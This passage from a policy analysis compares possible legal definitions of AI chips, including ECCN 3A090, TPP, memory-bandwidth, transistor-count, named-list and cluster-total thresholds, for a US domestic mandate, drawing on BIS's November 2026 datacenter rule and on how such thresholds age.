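But the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote 3A090 mainly to limit China's military use of AI, and its November rule gives examples such as more effective weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Controlling even a single chip makes sense for that purpose, because a foreign buyer can combine many small shipments. The domestic concern is usually what a developer does with a large number of chips, but a duty on every 3A090 chip would also apply to a student with one H100. O'Gara and colleagues argue that governance should focus on the few frontier developers, which they say typically use more than 100,000 H100s, and not on startups and academic researchers.

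The usual claim that industry already knows the definition is also weaker inside the United States. Exporters know it, but a startup that sells only to American customers, or a university that buys used servers, may not have encountered 3A090 before.

Congress would probably do best to borrow TPP and its technical notes but set its own thresholds. BIS has already shown that it can add up TPP across a datacenter. If a domestic reporting duty used the November rule's threshold of 12 million TPP, it would cover a company with 800 H100s but not the student or someone with a gaming PC.

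## What other definitions would cover the vendors that 3A090 misses?

A mandate on every datacenter accelerator, however slow, would cover most of the vendors that 3A090 misses, including makers of small inference cards and of reduced chips such as Nvidia's H20. But it would depend entirely on whether a chip counts as a datacenter product, which vendors can influence through their marketing. The other common proposals would add some of these products but miss others or bring in gaming PCs, laptops or ordinary web servers.

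### Comparing the definitions

The table applies 3A090 and seven alternatives to eleven products. It ignores triggers and uses one specific version of each alternative:

- Lower TPP: any chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more, at any density and for any market
- Memory: 3A090, plus any datacenter chip with a memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 GB/s
- Transistors: any package with at least 30 billion transistors, the figure BIS now uses for foundries
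- Equivalent: 3A090, plus "functionally equivalent" products, with no further explanation
- 2023 list: every datacenter accelerator on sale at the end of 2023, by name
- Cluster: every chip in a datacenter, of any kind, once their combined TPP exceeds 12 million
- Accelerators: every chip designed or marketed mainly for AI work in datacenters

"Yes" means covered and "No" means not covered. The cluster column gives the number of chips at which coverage starts.

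| Product | 3A090 | Lower TPP | Memory | Transistors | Equivalent | 2023 list | Cluster | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 (leading GPU) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | From 334 | Yes |
| Nvidia H20 (reduced GPU) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No | From 5,068 | Yes |
| Nvidia L2 (small datacenter card) | No | No | No | Yes | Unclear | No | From 7,773 | Yes |
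| Nvidia RTX 4090D (gaming card) | No | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear | No | From 2,549 | No |
| Google Ironwood TPU (cloud company's own chip) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | From 326 | Yes |
| Cerebras WSE-3 (wafer-scale chip) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | From 49 | Yes |
| Groq LPU, first generation (on-die memory) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | From 2,001 | Yes |
| Taalas HC1 (model built in) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | Yes |
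| AMD VC2802 (FPGA) | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | From 3,623 | Unclear |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | From 2,344 | Yes |
| Nvidia A100 (older GPU) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | From 2,404 | Yes |

Google hasn't published Ironwood's transistor count, but a chip with a TPP of about 37,000 almost certainly has more than 30 billion transistors. Huawei's 910B has a TPP of about 5,120, based on reported specifications, so its transistor count is harder to infer. It meets most of the definitions, but none of them would make Huawei obey a US law.

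### Lower TPP thresholds

The simplest change to 3A090 would be to drop the density test and cover every datacenter chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more. That would add the H20, Tenstorrent's n150 card and Nvidia's V100 from 2017. Covering the V100 would be the main needless burden, since it is old and weak by current standards.

Dropping the datacenter test as well would add mid-range gaming cards such as the RTX 4070, whose TPP is about 1,860. An even lower threshold would cover laptops, since Microsoft requires at least 40 trillion operations per second for its Copilot+ PCs, which at 8 bits is a TPP of 320. A mandate with a lower threshold therefore relies more on the datacenter test to exclude ordinary products.

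A vendor could still avoid the duty by selling a larger number of weaker chips. The L2 already falls just below 1,600.

### Memory bandwidth or capacity

A bandwidth threshold would add the chips that 3A090 underrates for inference, such as the H20 and probably AMD's MI308. It would also cover some processors that need fast memory for weather forecasting and other simulations, even though they do little AI work. If the threshold applied outside datacenters, it would cover the RTX 5090 too.

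A vendor could avoid a memory-bandwidth threshold by staying just below it, as Nvidia did with a card for China when the reported limit was 1,400 GB/s. A vendor could also move memory onto the die, because the Bureau of Industry and Security counts only DRAM bandwidth in its January 2026 licensing rule. Counting on-die memory too could extend the definition to even some laptop processors, because their caches can transfer more than 1,400 GB/s.

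Memory capacity is a worse measure. Apple has sold a desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory that its GPU can use, more than six times as much as an H100 has, while Groq's first LPU has only 230 megabytes.

### Transistor count

The Bureau of Industry and Security chose a transistor-count test for foundries because they can estimate the count without knowing what a chip does. A coverage definition based on transistor count would add the H20, the L2 and the HC1, and would avoid arguments about bit length. It would also cover many laptop and server processors, such as Apple's M3 Max.

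A 30-billion-transistor limit would also exclude a chip that 3A090 covers. Groq's first LPU has a TPP of 6,000, which meets 3A090.a, but only about 26.8 billion transistors. Other designers could also stay below the limit by devoting more of the die to short-format arithmetic or by splitting a processor into several packages. A transistor count therefore works better as a reason to ask for a chip's specifications than as the final test.

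### "Functionally equivalent" products

Huizenga's June amendment sets no numeric threshold for vendors to stay below, but small vendors may not know whether it covers them. Commerce could make it more predictable by defining equivalence with a benchmark. For example, a datacenter product might count as equivalent if it generates text from a specified public model at least half as fast as an H100. That would cover the H20, and it would test how fast the HC1 generates text, regardless of how its circuits multiply. However, vendors could tune their software to score badly on the test, and a startup could only run it on a finished chip, when it is too late to add a circuit.

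### A named list

Every vendor and distributor can see from a list exactly which products the duty covers, and a list burdens nobody by accident. But the list from the end of 2023 would cover only three of the table's products with certainty.

If a rule listed dies instead of products, vendors couldn't avoid it by renaming a product. The H100 and H20 share a die design, so one entry would cover both. But the RTX 4090D shares its die design with the L40, a datacenter card, so listing that die would also cover gaming cards. Chips that a company makes only for its own datacenters might not appear on the list unless the company had to report them.

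In its May 2025 guidance on Chinese accelerators, BIS named products only as examples. It described the chips it was concerned about and listed Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D among them. A mandate could also combine a general definition with a list of examples, so that vendors of well-known products would know they were covered and the definition would still cover new products.

### Every datacenter accelerator

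This definition would have no performance threshold, so a vendor could not avoid it by reducing a chip's speed. It would add Tarnwick's Tack, the L2 and every other small inference card.

A definition based on purpose would also cover some products that matter little, such as a university's prototype or a card that sorts images at a few trillion operations per second. A low minimum, such as a TPP of 400, would exclude many of these. Vendors could also describe an accelerator as a workstation card, a network processor or a CPU with AI features. The definition would need rules for these mixed products, while a TPP threshold applies to them as it does to any other product.

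### Total computing power in a cluster

A cluster definition adds up the chips in a datacenter, so it can cover thousands of H20s or gaming cards without applying to someone who owns a single chip. It suits duties such as reporting and audits, which fall on operators. It would not make a vendor build a feature into a chip unless customers demanded the feature.

Counting every processor would cover ordinary web hosting. A recent 128-core server CPU can have a TPP of about 4,200, so about 1,430 servers with two such CPUs each would together exceed 12 million TPP with no accelerators. A drafter could count only accelerators and GPUs, but would then need a chip definition again.

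An operator could try to stay below the threshold by splitting its chips among several sites. BIS's November 2026 rule addresses this.

### How the November 2026 rule counts a cluster

BIS (2026) says the rule's purpose is to stop companies from using remote computing to get around its restrictions on physical shipments. New section 744.24 requires a license to export, reexport or transfer covered items when the person knows that they are going to a datacenter that "is providing or will provide access to more than 12,000,000" in aggregate TPP to companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. This includes companies whose ultimate parent is based there.

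The threshold applies to the computing power these companies can use, not to the size of the datacenter. Suppose a Malaysian datacenter has 10,000 H100s and rents 750 of them to one Chinese company. Those 750 chips total about 11.9 million TPP, so the new section doesn't require a license, but it would if the company rented 760.

If the datacenter rents 400 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies, the chips' combined total processing performance is about 12.7 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says the rule doesn't make clear whether to add separate customers' totals together.

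The rule also counts "linked data centers", which are facilities whose physical or digital connections let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. A customer therefore couldn't avoid the threshold by spreading 800 H100s across four connected sites. Four sites that operated separately could probably avoid it, but the customer would have trouble using them to train one model.

According to Sheppard's *BIS Buys A New Toaster* (2026), five racks of Nvidia's GB200 system exceed the threshold, as do four racks of the newer GB300. Each rack holds 72 GPUs.

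BIS also relies on an older section of its rules to cover smaller arrangements. In the preamble, quoted by Holland & Knight, BIS says the section applies if a Chinese company is the main remote user of a datacenter, with more than half of its computing power. A 600-GPU facility that rents 310 H100s to a Chinese company provides it with only 4.9 million TPP, but would still need authorization under that reading. BIS says this has been the law since 2023, which Sheppard expects will surprise many companies.

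Exporters have to investigate their customers' customers. If a datacenter operator can't or won't explain how it checks its clients' ownership, BIS treats that as a warning sign and presumes the exporter knows about the prohibited use until the exporter resolves the problem.

Datacenters that already provide a "significant volume of compute power" to these companies need a license by February 17, 2027 to continue, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The rule doesn't expressly define that phrase. A domestic mandate that copied the rule would need to do so, and to state whether chips outside 3A090, which the November rule leaves out, count toward the total.

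### Matching 1,000 H100s with uncovered chips

One thousand H100s have a combined TPP of about 15.8 million. The table shows how many chips below each 3A090 threshold would match that total. The last row is a hypothetical chip as energy-efficient as the H100. The power figures are the chips' rated maximums and exclude servers, networking and cooling.

| Chip | Threshold it stays below | Chips needed | Chip power (megawatts) |
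|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | None | 1,000 | 0.7 |
| H20 | 2,400 for a very large datacenter chip | 6,686 | 2.7 |
| RTX 4090D | 4,800 for other chips | 3,363 | 1.4 |
| Hypothetical chip with a TPP of 1,599 | 1,600 for any datacenter chip | 9,902 | 0.7 |

The H20s would use about 2 megawatts more than the H100s. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that adds about $1.4 million a year if they run constantly. This is minor compared with the cost of the chips, which at reported prices would be $80 million to $100 million for the H20s and $25 million to $30 million for the H100s.

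Networking would cost much more than electricity. Suppose every chip has its own network port, each switch has 64 ports, and the buyer wants all the chips to communicate at full speed. Two layers of switches are enough for 1,000 H100s, which takes 48 switches and about 2,000 cables. The H20s need a third layer, which takes about 523 switches and 20,000 cables in all. If a switch costs $30,000 and a cable with its connectors costs $1,500, the network costs about $4 million for the H100s and $46 million for the H20s.

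A buyer could save money by using fewer ports, but the chips would then spend more time waiting for data during training. The expense or the delay would deter many buyers who had a choice, but a company that couldn't get H100s legally might still accept one or the other.

For generating text, the H20 can compare favorably with the H100. 838 H20s match the total memory bandwidth of 1,000 H100s and use about half as much power. A cluster threshold of 12 million TPP that counted every chip would allow 5,067 H20s, which have as much memory bandwidth as about 6,050 H100s. An operator that mainly runs finished models could therefore build a very capable cluster below the threshold.

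### What researchers propose

Aarne and Petrie treat 3A090 as proof that governments can define AI chips and as a starting point for an international agreement, but they don't recommend its exact thresholds. They say the October 2023 version covered the relevant chips, which seems too generous given how many H20s Nvidia sold. They would set a low threshold for registering datacenter chips, because a registry is cheap and makes it easier to add stricter oversight later.

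They would probably exempt consumer GPUs. They argue that there aren't enough of these cards for one buyer to assemble a very large cluster unnoticed, and that inspectors and intelligence agencies would soon find a major company using them. Governments could also ask distributors to show that a random sample of cards went to ordinary consumers, or encourage vendors to limit what consumer chips can run, as game consoles do.

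In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) also focus on AI accelerators and leave out consumer GPUs and CPUs. They don't claim those chips are harmless, and they leave that question to later research. One practical reason for the narrower scope is that older and general-purpose chips often lack built-in security features.

Their analysis also suggests a limit on cluster definitions, because hidden clusters get harder to find as they shrink. Tracking each new chip from the factory can work for a prohibited cluster of any size. Satellites can reliably find facilities above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. BIS's threshold is less than a tenth of that size, and even the 6,686 H20s use only 2.7 megawatts. A mandate with a threshold that low would depend on sales records and honest declarations.

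The architectural limits that Ning and Wentzlaff propose would make any of these definitions finer-grained but would create more work for vendors and regulators.

These proposals are easier to combine if a mandate has more than one threshold. Every datacenter accelerator could go on a register, while only faster chips would need a built-in feature and only large clusters would need audits. A small vendor would then have to file paperwork but not redesign its chip.

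### How thresholds age

A fixed TPP threshold covers more ordinary products as chips improve. Nvidia's xx80 gaming card, usually its second-fastest at launch, had a TPP of about 1,900 in 2020, 3,100 in 2022 and 3,600 in 2025. Another increase of a third would bring the next xx80 to 4,800, the threshold at which 3A090 covers even gaming cards.

Export rules for computers had this problem in the 1990s, when they used a measure called composite theoretical performance. A 1997 law required exporters to notify the government before shipping computers above 2,000 million theoretical operations per second to certain countries, including China. The president could raise that threshold only after reporting to Congress and waiting 180 days. By 1999, the threshold covered an Apple desktop, the Power Mac G4.

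The government kept raising its limits, which reached 190 billion operations per second in 2002. In April 2006 BIS replaced the measure with adjusted peak performance, which counts floating-point operations on numbers of at least 64 bits and gives extra weight to vector processors. The first threshold was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second. By 2018 BIS had raised it to 29 trillion.

The new measure then became outdated because AI developers switched to shorter numbers. A measure of 64-bit arithmetic no longer identified the chips that mattered most for AI, and BIS wrote 3A090 with a separate formula. TPP could become outdated in the same way if memory or communication comes to matter much more than arithmetic, so a review should consider the formula as well as the threshold.

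As chips get faster, there is reason to raise the threshold so that it doesn't cover ordinary products. But Koopmanschap and Barten warn that dangerous capabilities may need less computing power as AI software improves, which is a reason to lower it. Aarne and Petrie answer that the same software improvements also help the developers with the most chips, who can stay ahead and build defenses, so they think governing the most advanced systems is enough. Their argument depends on defenders acting quickly, and it does little to address the risk from a stolen model that already runs well on old chips.

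Congress could deal with aging thresholds in several ways.

A law could require the agency to review its definition every year after public comment. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that leading datacenter chips double in speed every 1.43 years. At that rate, these chips would become about 1.6 times as fast between annual reviews and 2.6 times as fast between reviews two years apart. With a fixed schedule, vendors would know when changes might come. The law should specify what happens if the agency misses a deadline, and the safest default is to keep the old threshold.

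**Indexing.** The threshold could instead be a share of the fastest chip's TPP, such as 10%. With the B200 as the reference, it would be 3,600. With Nvidia's newer Rubin GPU, it would be 14,000 based on the advertised training speed of 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, or 20,000 based on the advertised inference speed of 50,000 trillion. The H100 would stay covered at 14,000 but not at 20,000. Competitors' duties would also depend on Nvidia's product launches and advertising.

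Under **agency discretion**, the agency could change the threshold whenever it saw a problem. This is the fastest method, and it would have let BIS add the H20 within weeks. It also makes coverage hard to predict for a startup that needs two or three years to design a chip. The agency may not make the decision, since according to BIS's announcement, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule.

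Scheduled review seems best for a duty that requires new hardware, because designers need notice. Discretion is easier to justify for adding a product to a register or requiring an audit, since the vendor can comply without changing the chip. Indexing could still help by triggering an early review, for example when the fastest chip's TPP has doubled since the last review.
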